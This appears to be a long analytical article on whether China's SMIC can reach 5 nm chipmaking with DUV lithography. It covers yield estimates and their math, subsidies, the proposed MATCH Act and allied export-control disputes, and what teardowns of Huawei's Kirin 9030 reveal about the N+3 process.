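Alignment errors add up too, though more slowly. The newest ASML immersion scanner, the NXT:2150i, has an overlay error below 1 nm, while a model approved for China has 1.6 nm, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A pattern that depends on four successive alignments would therefore be off by about 3.2 nm on the older machine and 2 nm on the newer one. The cut in the earlier example had a total margin of only 5 nm. A fab can reduce the number of successive alignments by aligning several masks to the same marks. Chinese fabs also bought some better scanners before the Dutch government stopped the sales, so their existing lines may have smaller alignment errors than new ones.

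Yield falls abruptly when this margin runs out, because one exposure prints many millions of cuts or vias and a shift moves all of them together. A shift within the margin does no harm, but one that exceeds it by a nanometer or two makes connections fail all over the chip. Tom's Hardware likewise reports that yield can collapse abruptly in wiring layers, while transistors tend to get worse gradually.

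More steps also take more time. Sam Wang, a consultant quoted in LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, expects lower yields and longer cycle times. A common rule of thumb is that a wafer needs one to one and a half days per mask, so 30 extra masks would add 30 to 45 days. If a wafer takes four and a half months instead of three, the fab has 50% more wafers tied up in production. Improvement also slows, because engineers can test a change from start to finish fewer than three times a year instead of four, although they can still run shorter tests on part of the process.

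All of this raises the cost of a wafer, because machines are a fab's largest expense and each wafer occupies them for longer. The extra masks add a fixed cost for each new chip design. If they cost $5 million, say, they add $5 to each chip in a run of a million and $100 to each chip in a run of 50,000. Huawei can spread that cost over the sales of a popular phone, but a small chip designer can't. A 5 nm process might therefore work for a few big customers but be too expensive for most of the industry.

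Tight patterning also limits what designers can draw. Ahmad and Wagner found only one library of standard cells in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor. TSMC's N6 also has a faster library with three fins, which designers use for the circuits that limit a chip's speed. Ahmad and Wagner attribute SMIC's limited selection to its small customer base and China's weaker design software, so DUV isn't the only cause. Rigid wiring rules can also waste space, which makes chips bigger and lowers their yield.

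### Why large chips lose the most

The simplest formula for yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the share of chips that work, A is the chip's area in square centimeters, and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. If defects land at random, the formula gives the chance that a chip has none. The Kirin 9030 measures about 1.4 cm², while a large AI chip might measure 6 cm².

| Chip | Yield at D = 0.1 per cm² | Yield at D = 0.5 per cm² |
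|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1.4 cm² | 87% | 50% |
| AI chip, 6 cm² | 55% | 5% |

A 300 mm wafer holds roughly 450 of the phone chips or 90 of the AI chips. At the higher defect density, the fab gets more than 200 good phone chips per wafer but only four or five good AI chips. A phone maker could tolerate that yield, but an AI chip company would have great difficulty with it.

The 40 extra steps also reduce the yield of large chips more than that of phone chips. If 99.5 percent of phone chips survive each step, the steps together add about 0.14 defects per square centimeter. At that density, 82 percent of the phone chips survive all 40 steps, but only 42 percent of the 6 cm² chips do.

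The formula is too pessimistic in two ways. Real defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one chip ruin only that chip. AI processors also have many identical cores, so a company can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip. But the formula covers only random defects, not the sudden losses that misalignment can cause.

Huawei seems to have designed around this problem. Its 2025 AI processor, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, the smaller die would raise yield from 26 to 45 percent, but each processor has about 40 percent less logic silicon.

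### Estimates of SMIC's yields

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced processes, and a teardown can't measure them because it only examines chips that passed their tests. The public numbers come from analysts, journalists and unnamed sources.

The best-known estimate comes from a February 2024 *Financial Times* story headlined "China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs". It reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm products. Citing experts, it put SMIC's 7 nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's, according to Asia Times. It also forecast 5 nm Huawei chips "as early as this year". *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024) was scornful of the anonymous sourcing, and the forecast was wrong, since Huawei's phones still used the older N+2 process well into 2025. The yield figure could still have been right,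 but it describes a young process and is now nearly three years old.

The *Financial Times* figures have also changed as others repeated them. In March 2025, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed a report from the news site Wccftech that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with a third of the yield. The numbers are almost the same, but the yield is now given for 5 nm instead of 7 nm. The report also said Huawei would make the Ascend 910C on the 5 nm process, although that processor combines two older 910B chips. These problems make the report very weak evidence about 5 nm.

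Several other estimates have a clearer origin. LaPedus, writing in mid-2025, gives one from the investment bank TD Cowen, based on checks with suppliers, and one from a model by Wang. In February 2025, the *Financial Times* published a new figure for Huawei's AI chips, which TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) summarizes. Wccftech quotes the passage, which relies on two people with knowledge of the matter. Wccftech also reported estimates by the banks Morgan Stanley and Mizuho in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* and another story. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* repeats a Bloomberg figure for Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei in AI chips.

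| Estimate | Process or chip | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, February 2024 (Asia Times) | 7 nm | 50% | Guess |
| Same | 5 nm | 30–40% | Guess |
| *Financial Times*, February 2025 (TrendForce) | Huawei's latest AI chips | Near 40%, up from 20% a year earlier | Two unnamed people |
| Kiwoom Securities, 2025 (SemiWiki) | 5 nm | About 30% | Analyst's expectation |
| TD Cowen, mid-2025 (LaPedus) | 7 nm | 60–70%, up from under 40% in late 2023 | Supplier checks |
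| Same | "5.5 nm" pilot line | Below 20% | Analyst's belief |
| Wang, mid-2025 (LaPedus) | 7 nm class | 46% to 25%, by chip | Model |
| Same | 5 nm class | 36% to 15%, by chip | Model |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 (Wccftech) | Ascend 910B | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | Bank's estimate |
| Mizuho, 2025 (Wccftech) | SMIC, for Ascend chips | About 30% | Bank's estimate |
| Bloomberg, late 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | Cambricon's largest dies, N+2 | About 20% | Press report |

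Two rumored yield figures for SMIC's 5 nm process deserve little weight. According to Wccftech, a tipster on the Chinese social network Weibo claimed 60 to 70 percent, but others rejected the claim. Xataka On's *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips* gives 30 percent without a clear source.

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from comparing chips of different sizes. If TD Cowen's 60 to 70 percent refers to a phone chip of about 1.4 cm², the yield formula implies roughly 0.26 to 0.36 defects per square centimeter. A 665 mm² AI die on the same process would then yield only 9 to 18 percent. That is close to Bloomberg's figure for Cambricon and well below the 30 to 40 percent that others give for Huawei. Huawei may be reaching the higher figures by selling chips with some cores switched off. SMIC also didn't make all of Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis says Huawei obtained more than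 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, so the *Financial Times* figure of 40 percent may be weaker evidence of SMIC's yield than it appears.

Wang's model is the most useful for 5 nm because it treats both generations the same way. Moving to 5 nm cuts yield by about a fifth for a phone processor, at the high end of his range, and by two-fifths for a large AI accelerator, at the low end. But the projected N+4 process would fit nearly 50 percent more transistors than N+2 into the same area. If Wang's chips are the same size on both processes, a 5 nm wafer would contain about 16 percent more working transistors for phone chips but about 11 percent fewer for large AI chips, and it would cost more in both cases. On these numbers, 5 nm makes some sense for phones and very little for large AI chips, unless the new transistors are much more efficient.

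All these predictions depend on how SMIC would pattern the wiring. A commenter on SemiWiki argues that the low predictions assume repeated litho-etch, and that SAQP would be simpler where the layout allows it.

No solid yield figure for N+3 has come out in 2026, but the process is clearly past pilot production. The "5.5 nm" process in TD Cowen's estimate was probably N+3, and within months of that estimate SMIC was supplying N+3 chips for Huawei's flagship phones. Huawei also planned to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR processors on N+3 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Yields may still be poor. An investor note from Dolphin Research lists low yields on 7 nm-class processes and heavy equipment spending among the reasons SMIC's margins are unlikely to improve much in 2026.

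### What a poor yield costs

A customer who pays for whole wafers also pays for the chips that don't work. If SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more per wafer than TSMC and got a third as many good chips, each good chip would cost 4.2 to 4.5 times as much. This estimate assumes the 2024 figures are accurate, and the gap at 7 nm is probably smaller now because yields have improved. For 5 nm, Kiwoom expected a price 50 percent above TSMC's with a yield of about 30 percent.

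Prices also aren't a reliable measure of SMIC's costs. SMIC could charge Huawei more because Huawei has no other supplier, or less because the government covers part of the bill. Morgan Stanley put one Ascend 910B at 50,000 yuan in 2025 and a 910C at 110,000 yuan, but the second figure appears to include packaging, and neither shows what SMIC spends on a wafer.

The yield a process needs to be cost-effective depends on what the chip sells for, so the 70 percent minimum that Xataka On gives can't be right for every chip. Suppose a 5 nm wafer costs SMIC $30,000 (an illustrative figure) and has 0.5 defects per square centimeter. A 1.4 cm² phone chip then costs about $135 in silicon. That is tolerable in Huawei's most expensive phones but far too much for the roughly $100 phones that use MediaTek's Helio G99.

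AI chips can be viable at a much lower yield. A wafer fits about 140 dies of 400 mm², and at the same defect density only 19 work. Those 19 are enough for nine two-die processors, with about $3,300 of silicon in each. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Memory, packaging and development also cost money, but a 14 percent yield wouldn't by itself make such a processor unprofitable.

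### Would subsidies solve the problem?

The standard reply to the skeptics is that China's government wants its own supply of advanced chips and will subsidize production at yields that no commercial foundry would accept. It already seems to be doing so. heise online reports that N+3 is probably viable only with subsidies. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its best processes, N+2 and N+3, to its rival Hua Hong because the government told it to.

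SMIC can also use its profits to cover some of the losses on an inefficient advanced line. Dobler (2026) reports in *SMIC übertrifft die eigene Prognose bei Umsatz und Marge* that it had revenue of $3.19 billion and a margin of 29.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Its net profit rose 123.4 percent from a year earlier, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). These results are poor evidence that SMIC's advanced lines make money, because Zhao Haijun, its co-chief executive, credited stronger demand for AI-related products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which generally don't need a 7 nm process. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, also attributes the profits of Chinese foundries to older generations of chips.

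Export controls help SMIC here as well. They keep many foreign AI chips out of China, and *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes the result as a captive market. SMIC was already using 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. Its customers for advanced chips can't go to TSMC, so they may accept prices that would ruin SMIC in an open market.

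Yields also improve with practice. By TD Cowen's estimate, SMIC's 7 nm yield rose from under 40 percent to between 60 and 70 percent in less than two years. For a 1.4 cm² chip, that means defect density fell by roughly half or more. If a new 5 nm process started at a 20 percent yield and halved its defect density, its yield would reach about 45 percent, which would be good enough for expensive phones. But a 5 nm process would have more steps and less margin for error, so the improvement could take longer.

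Smaller dies are the better answer for AI chips. Although TechInsights has warned about N+3, its *The $100 Billion Question* argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. SemiAnalysis likewise thinks Huawei could get millions of AI dies from SMIC, even under conservative yield assumptions.

So the subsidy reply is convincing for expensive phones and for AI or military chips that the state wants at almost any price, but not for cheap phones or exports, where SMIC's customers have to compete with companies that buy from TSMC. Subsidies also don't solve the problem of volume. For 400 mm² AI dies, a fab with 0.5 defects per square centimeter needs about five times as many wafers, and about five times as much scanner time, as a fab with 0.1 to make the same number of working chips. SMIC can't use subsidies to buy scanners that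 the Dutch government won't let ASML sell to it.

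## The dispute over whether wider export bans would stop China

SMIC's most advanced fabs can't buy ASML's NXT:1980i immersion scanner, but most other Chinese fabs still can. Many American lawmakers want to ban sales of such machines to all of China, while ASML and the Dutch government think a ban would do more harm than good. The lawmakers may soon succeed. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill on December 8. It includes the MATCH Act, which would push US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking tools to China.

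A ban on new sales could limit how many 5 nm chips SMIC makes, but it couldn't stop SMIC from making a few if its process works, because China would still have the scanners it already owns. A ban on servicing would go further by affecting those scanners too.

### Why supporters want to cover the whole country

Supporters of a country-wide ban argue that if any Chinese fab can buy a tool, the advanced fabs can probably gain access to it, since an etching machine works equally well for companies on and off the Entity List. SemiAnalysis was making this argument by October 2024. A year later, the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that controls must apply to all of China to be effective, and must cover components as well as finished machines.

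McGuire (2025), who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, makes the case in more detail in *Protecting the Foundation*, his November 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee. His main complaint about the Entity List is that it can't keep up. He names fabs tied to Huawei, often across the street from listed ones, and new SMIC sites that are officially for 28 nm chips but that he believes are working on finer processes. He also names GTX Semiconductor, which he calls a front that its listed parent created to get around the restrictions.

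A listing can also come too late. Five fabs now under comprehensive US controls, including SwaySure and SiEn, were among the top thirty customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024, and listing them afterward did not remove the machines they had already bought.

A country-wide ban avoids these problems because officials only have to check whether the machine is going to China, without working out who the buyer really is. Smugglers could still try to bring tools in through other countries, but that would be hard with a large scanner that its maker's engineers have to install.

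The broader of the two export bans McGuire suggests would cover every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the only size chipmakers use for advanced chips. It would also stop most new Chinese production at 90 nm and below, including ordinary chips for cars and appliances. McGuire considers this a benefit because he worries that China will dominate the market for older chips. But someone who only wants to keep China from making 5 nm chips has much less reason to accept it.

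His narrower proposal covers the tools that the Commerce Department already treats as chokepoints but bars only from certain fabs. These tools, which include the older immersion scanners, matter far more to SMIC's chances of making 5 nm chips in quantity.

### The gap between American and allied rules

Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China's advanced fabs many tools that American companies can't, and can service the machines there. McGuire, citing the House committee, says that revenue at ASML and Tokyo Electron from Chinese customers closed to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50 percent.

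These figures are good evidence that when the United States acts alone, some of the business goes to its allies. They don't show how much the restrictions slowed the fabs, because a replacement tool may arrive later or work less well.

Export bans on parts have the same problem. If an American supplier has to stop selling to a Chinese toolmaker, a Japanese one may be able to replace it. Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers of the subsystems inside chipmaking tools, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing vendors.

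McGuire proposes suspending the exemption that 33 countries have from the foreign direct product rule, then restoring it for any country that fully matches the US controls. He thinks the rule has already worked, because American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese fabs slowed in the three months after the December 2024 rules.

That evidence is thin because it covers one quarter and only American companies, which had little choice but to obey. We can infer very little from it about what ASML would do if Washington told it to stop selling and the Dutch government told it to continue.

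### What the MATCH Act would ban

Lawmakers introduced two versions of the bill in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Both would keep certain tools out of all of China and cut certain companies off from almost all foreign tools.

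The country-wide ban would cover every immersion DUV scanner, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i. Chinese fabs already can't buy the newer models. The ban would also cover cobalt deposition tools, cryogenic etching machines (which cut deep holes at very low temperatures), and tools that make vertical connections through a chip. Tools that already need a license for every Chinese destination would stay controlled. Officials would add other tools that China can't make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Foreign companies that already run fabs in China could keep buying tools for those fabs.

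The other part of the bill applies to facilities, including Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips and, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), every facility run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. A SMIC fab making 28 nm chips would lose its foreign suppliers, as would one making 7 nm chips. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying equipment for older fabs and later moving it to advanced ones. The bill also treats Chinese toolmakers as covered facilities, which would cut off their supply of foreign parts.

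The definition of servicing covers repairs, calibration, software updates, training, remote help and even passing on good maintenance practice. The ban would apply to nearly any foreign tool at the covered facilities. For immersion scanners and the other tools on the country-wide list, it would apply at every Chinese-owned fab, including those that make only older chips.

### How the bill would bring allies into line

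Allies would have 150 days after the bill became law to adopt similar controls. The bill would let them use policies that differ from the American rules but have "the same practical effect." US officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. Chinese fabs could therefore have up to 240 days to order more machines. Before granting an extension, officials would have to report what they had done to prevent such stockpiling.

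If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to that ally's machines. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines or restrict how foreign companies use the American parts in them. Restricting parts looks easier to enforce. ASML's scanners depend on light sources from companies such as Cymer, an American firm that ASML owns, and the United States has a much stronger claim over a part leaving its own territory than over a finished machine leaving the Netherlands.

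The two April versions differ in several ways:

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | None |
| Step before US controls reach an ally's machines | Officials list the allies that haven't matched the controls | Officials certify for each ally that diplomacy has failed and that delay would undermine US security |
| Export categories covered unless officials exempt a tool | 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 | 3B993 |
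| Volume at which China counts as making its own version | "High volume," with no figure | 75 percent of demand from China and the other countries the bill targets |

The differences between the House and Senate versions of the MATCH Act could matter a lot, although ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the two as identical in substance. The House version would expire after five years, which is probably too soon for anyone who expects China to need a decade to replace ASML. The Senate version would stay in force, but it would give a reluctant administration more room to avoid a confrontation, since officials could say they hadn't yet exhausted diplomacy.

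Lawmakers have also changed the bill since April. One amendment removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. McGuire told Reuters that the version in the defense bill is softer than the original but would still stop toolmakers from using American technology in some of the important machines they can now sell to China. The April texts are therefore a better guide to how the law would work than to exactly which tools it would cover.

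### Its place in the defense bill

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than one that has to pass alone. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to amend the bill with three export control measures aimed at China. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and he gave it on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

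On the morning of December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year. The defense bill released later that day included the act. As of December 9, the House had not voted on the bill but could do so within days.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

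ASML's main public argument is that a ban would help its future competitors. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, said in October that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In December, ASML publicly opposed the MATCH Act and warned of knock-on effects throughout the chip industry (Boero 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*).

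ASML's reasoning is sound, though the company has a financial interest in the outcome. A new toolmaker needs customers who will run its machines on real wafers and report what goes wrong. A fab has little reason to take that risk when it can buy a proven ASML scanner, but it has to work with the Chinese toolmaker if it can't.

McGuire's own figures are consistent with this. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, to 14 percent, while the United States was tightening its controls. But the Chinese government was also pushing hard for self-sufficiency, so the controls can't explain all of the growth.

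The argument is strongest for etching and deposition. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese machines of these types are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and their makers couldn't quickly replace whole fleets of foreign tools. In these markets, a ban might soon give Chinese toolmakers the customers they need.

The argument that wider bans would help Chinese toolmakers by sending them more orders is much weaker for lithography, where China is far behind. McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China is 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines, presumably its EUV scanners. China could build an immersion scanner sooner, but extra orders won't produce one quickly.

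Even if ASML is right that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, it could still delay China for several years. Suppose, to use invented dates, that Chinese companies would have a good immersion scanner in 2034 without a ban and in 2031 with one. A ban that began in 2027 would keep new foreign scanners out of Chinese fabs for four years before a domestic machine was ready. ASML would then face a strong Chinese competitor three years earlier than it would without the ban. Both sides can therefore agree about the acceleration and still disagree about whether a ban is worth it.

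The United States and its allies would also lose some leverage. While Chinese fabs depend on ASML, governments can threaten to cut them off in response to something worse, but they can't use that threat again after carrying it out. Supporters of wider bans reply that the threat loses value anyway as Chinese companies stockpile machines. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), CXMT and YMTC already have enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion.

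Stockpiling is a reason to act quickly, but it also means that a ban on sales alone would take years to have its full effect. That is why servicing has become so important to the dispute. McGuire doubts that China could keep its DUV scanners running without ASML, while ChinaTalk points out that many of the engineers who maintain them in China are Chinese and would stay.

Burn Lin, a pioneer of immersion lithography, doubted that any American restrictions could completely halt China's progress. This is a good objection to a ban intended to stop China altogether, but a less convincing one to a ban intended only to reduce the number of advanced chips China makes over the next five years.

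### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports, but it objects most strongly to Washington deciding what to restrict. Stanciuc reports that in November the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners." The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated the point in Beijing on November 25, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). On November 30, the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also voiced serious concerns. He thinks allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

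The prime minister, Rob Jetten, also objected to the act's substance, calling it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. The Dutch government prefers to decide on licenses case by case, a discretion that supporters of a country-wide ban want to remove.

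ChinaTalk replies that the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American jurisdiction abroad by letting the United States use the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling through other countries. But letting the United States police resellers in third countries does not mean they would let it overrule licenses issued by their own governments.

A similar effort failed in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume work, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different because the United States has spent years negotiating with its allies and because the pipeline mattered more to Europe's security than tool sales do.

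Even so, a similar standoff would put ASML in a difficult position. China could penalize it for obeying Washington, under rules against complying with foreign sanctions, and the United States could cut off its American parts if it refused. But a cutoff would also delay machines for Intel and for TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, so Washington would be reluctant to impose one. The law would work far better if the Dutch agreed to it, but unilateral pressure may make them less willing.

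Some European politicians also accuse Washington of a double standard, since it wants ASML to stop selling older machines to China while Nvidia sells advanced AI chips there. The defense bill partly addresses this by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Washington still allows sales of the previous generation, the H200, case by case.

### How much money would ASML lose?

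China provided nearly €11 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about a third. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that the act would put €5 billion to €7 billion of the company's sales at risk, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the cost to the company at up to $9 billion.

IO+ also reports that Dassen warned a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That would be nearly half of its 2025 revenue in China, which seems too much for servicing alone. The figure probably includes lost sales of new machines.

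All these numbers overstate the loss if other customers buy the machines instead. Morningstar thought ASML could redirect most of the demand because chipmakers elsewhere want its machines so much. ASML hasn't endorsed that estimate, but its own forecast makes it more plausible. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide only about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, and describes the company's third-quarter results as strong. Even if total revenue only stayed level, ASML would be replacing more than €4 billion of lost Chinese sales in a single year.

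ASML can replace a canceled Chinese order with one from its queue only while it has more orders than it can fill. In a downturn, the cancellation could leave a machine without a buyer. Some customers also want newer models than those ASML sells to China, so it can't always sell them the same machine.

Servicing income is harder to replace because ASML can send its engineers elsewhere, but the scanners they repair would stay in China. The revenue argument is therefore fairly weak against a ban on new scanners in 2026 and stronger against a ban on servicing. The argument concerns ASML's losses, though, and a ban that is expensive for the company could still slow China down.

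### The facts behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much friction with the Netherlands to accept in order to delay China's chipmakers. Much of the rest depends on four factual questions.

The dispute depends partly on how close SMIC is to 5 nm. If it can get there with the scanners it has, a wider ban would come too late to prevent a first 5 nm chip and could only limit volume. If it still needs scanners with better overlay, extending the ban to older models would add little, because SMIC already can't legally buy the better ones.

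The number of tools a 5 nm line needs determines how much a limit on tool sales would hurt. The more scanner time each wafer takes, the more chips SMIC loses for every machine it can't get. But if Chinese companies have already bought enough scanners for several years, a sales ban would have little effect until they wanted to expand.

Whether a wider ban is needed also depends on how the advanced fabs get their tools. If they get most of them through unlisted Chinese companies, only a country-wide ban would stop the diversion. If they buy most of them legally from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, Japan and the Netherlands could cut off much of the supply by matching the American rules for those fabs, while leaving the rest of the Chinese market open.

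Finally, the effect of a wider ban depends on how soon China can replace foreign machines, parts and maintenance with its own. A ban could hold back Chinese production for most of a decade if a good domestic immersion scanner is ten years away, but if one is only two or three years away, ASML would lose a large market for a short delay.

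## What teardowns show about SMIC's most advanced process

SMIC doesn't publish the dimensions of its advanced processes, so nearly all the solid public evidence about how close it is to 5 nm comes from teardowns. In a teardown, a laboratory buys a Huawei phone that contains an SMIC chip, cuts the chip open and measures it. The most advanced SMIC process found in a product is N+3, which falls short of 5 nm on density, pitch and performance.

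### How a teardown works

Analysts first take the chip out of its package and photograph the whole die. This picture, the die shot, shows how much area each processor core, cache and graphics unit takes up, but the transistors are too small to see. To measure those, the laboratory cuts thin slices through the chip and puts them under an electron microscope. A scanning electron microscope images a surface, while a transmission electron microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice and can show finer detail. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) combines both with chemical analysis of the materials. (HiSilicon is Huawei's chip design arm.)

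A slice across the fins shows the standard cell height and the spacing of the M0 and M2 wires, while a slice at right angles to it shows the gate pitch and the M1 wires.

Each image in Ahmad and Wagner's teardown covers a tiny part of the chip, so it's easy to look in the wrong place. The narrowest images are 321 nm across, on a die nearly 12 mm wide. They once tried to image the logic in the graphics processor and found unusual rows with three fins of one type and five of the other. Chemical mapping showed that they had cut into a neighboring block of memory. Their finding that the Kirin 9030 uses only one library of standard cells is therefore best supported for the processor cores, where they measured it directly.

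The measurements also have errors of a nanometer or more. On TSMC's N6, Ahmad and Wagner measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nm, but they put the true figure near 40 nm and attribute the difference to sparse wiring where they sampled. A difference of one or two nanometers between two processes may therefore be measurement error.

Teardowns show nothing about yield and little about volume, and they can't prove which scanner printed a layer. Ahmad and Wagner say they can tell double patterning from quadruple patterning in their images but can't determine the wavelength of the light. The microscope images are consistent with SMIC making N+3 without EUV, but the belief that it does so is based mostly on the export ban.

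A process flow analysis tries to work out every step the fab took to make a chip. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of masks for N+3 and the patterning method for each layer. A mask count is a much better guide to cost than a density figure, but analysts still have to infer it from the finished structure.

### From N+1 to N+3

SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping chips made on N+1, its first 7 nm process. SMIC became famous for the next process, N+2.

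Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, and among the first to use its 5 nm process, N5, until export controls ended the relationship in late 2020. Huawei then had to use Qualcomm processors limited to 4G in its flagship phones. In August 2023 it launched the Mate 60 Pro with its own processor, the Kirin 9000s, but did not say who had made it.

TechInsights had initial results within a day. The die measured 107 mm², compared with 105 mm² for the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei, and identifying features on it indicated that SMIC had made it. Its dimensions were too small for SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of known 5 nm chips. Measurements of the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the lowest metal layers then put it in the 7 nm class. Analysts call a chip "7 nm" based on this kind of comparison with chips from known processes.

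For Huawei, this was a step back from 5 nm to 7 nm manufacturing. Its designers dropped one of the Kirin 9000's two large AI cores from the N+2 phone chips, leaving one large and one small. Ahmad and Wagner think they probably did this to save area.

Heise online notes that N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7. N+2 has roughly 93 million transistors per square millimeter and N7 has roughly 91 million, but any two 7 nm processes might have similar densities.

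Huawei stayed on N+2 for the Kirin 9010 and 9020, and by 2025 many people expected a better process. That May it launched the MateBook Fold, a laptop with the new Kirin X90 processor. Huawei didn't disclose the process, and reports in China said the chip was SMIC's first at 5 nm. According to LaPedus, the story spread as a major achievement before TechInsights opened the laptop. In June, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) identified the process as N+2, the same one used in the 2023 phone, and concluded that SMIC probably couldn't yet make a 5 nm equivalent at scale.

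In that same article, TechInsights used "5nm" and "N+3" as two names for one process, which nobody had yet seen in a product. Six months later, N+3 appeared in a phone, and TechInsights put it in the 7 nm class. Reports from before December 2025 about SMIC's "5 nm" process may therefore be about N+3.

### Two laboratories examine the Kirin 9030

On December 8, 2025, TechInsights published a report on the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. It called SMIC's N+3 process a "scaled extension" of N+2, according to Reuters' *Huawei's latest handset uses improved China-made chip, report shows* (2025). Bloomberg's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) quotes TechInsights as crediting SMIC with "incremental but meaningful scaling" over the previous generation. TechInsights said publicly that N+3 is well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes,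 but it gave no density figure with that conclusion and sells its detailed measurements to subscribers.

TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), published a week later, is more favorable, describing N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology." But it is a short article about the whole phone, including its cameras and battery, so the earlier statement about measured dimensions deserves more weight.

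SemiAnalysis published the numbers in June 2026. It had just opened a laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon, to compete with TechInsights, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*. Both companies rank N+3 below 5 nm processes. Their agreement is reassuring because they use separate equipment and, as rivals, have no commercial reason to repeat each other's mistakes.

Ahmad and Wagner also cut up MediaTek's Helio G99, which TSMC makes on N6, for comparison. The Helio is a budget chip about a fifth the size of the Kirin, so comparing their speeds would be pointless. But the laboratory imaged both chips in the same way, so comparing their dimensions is more reliable than using figures from TSMC's marketing material.

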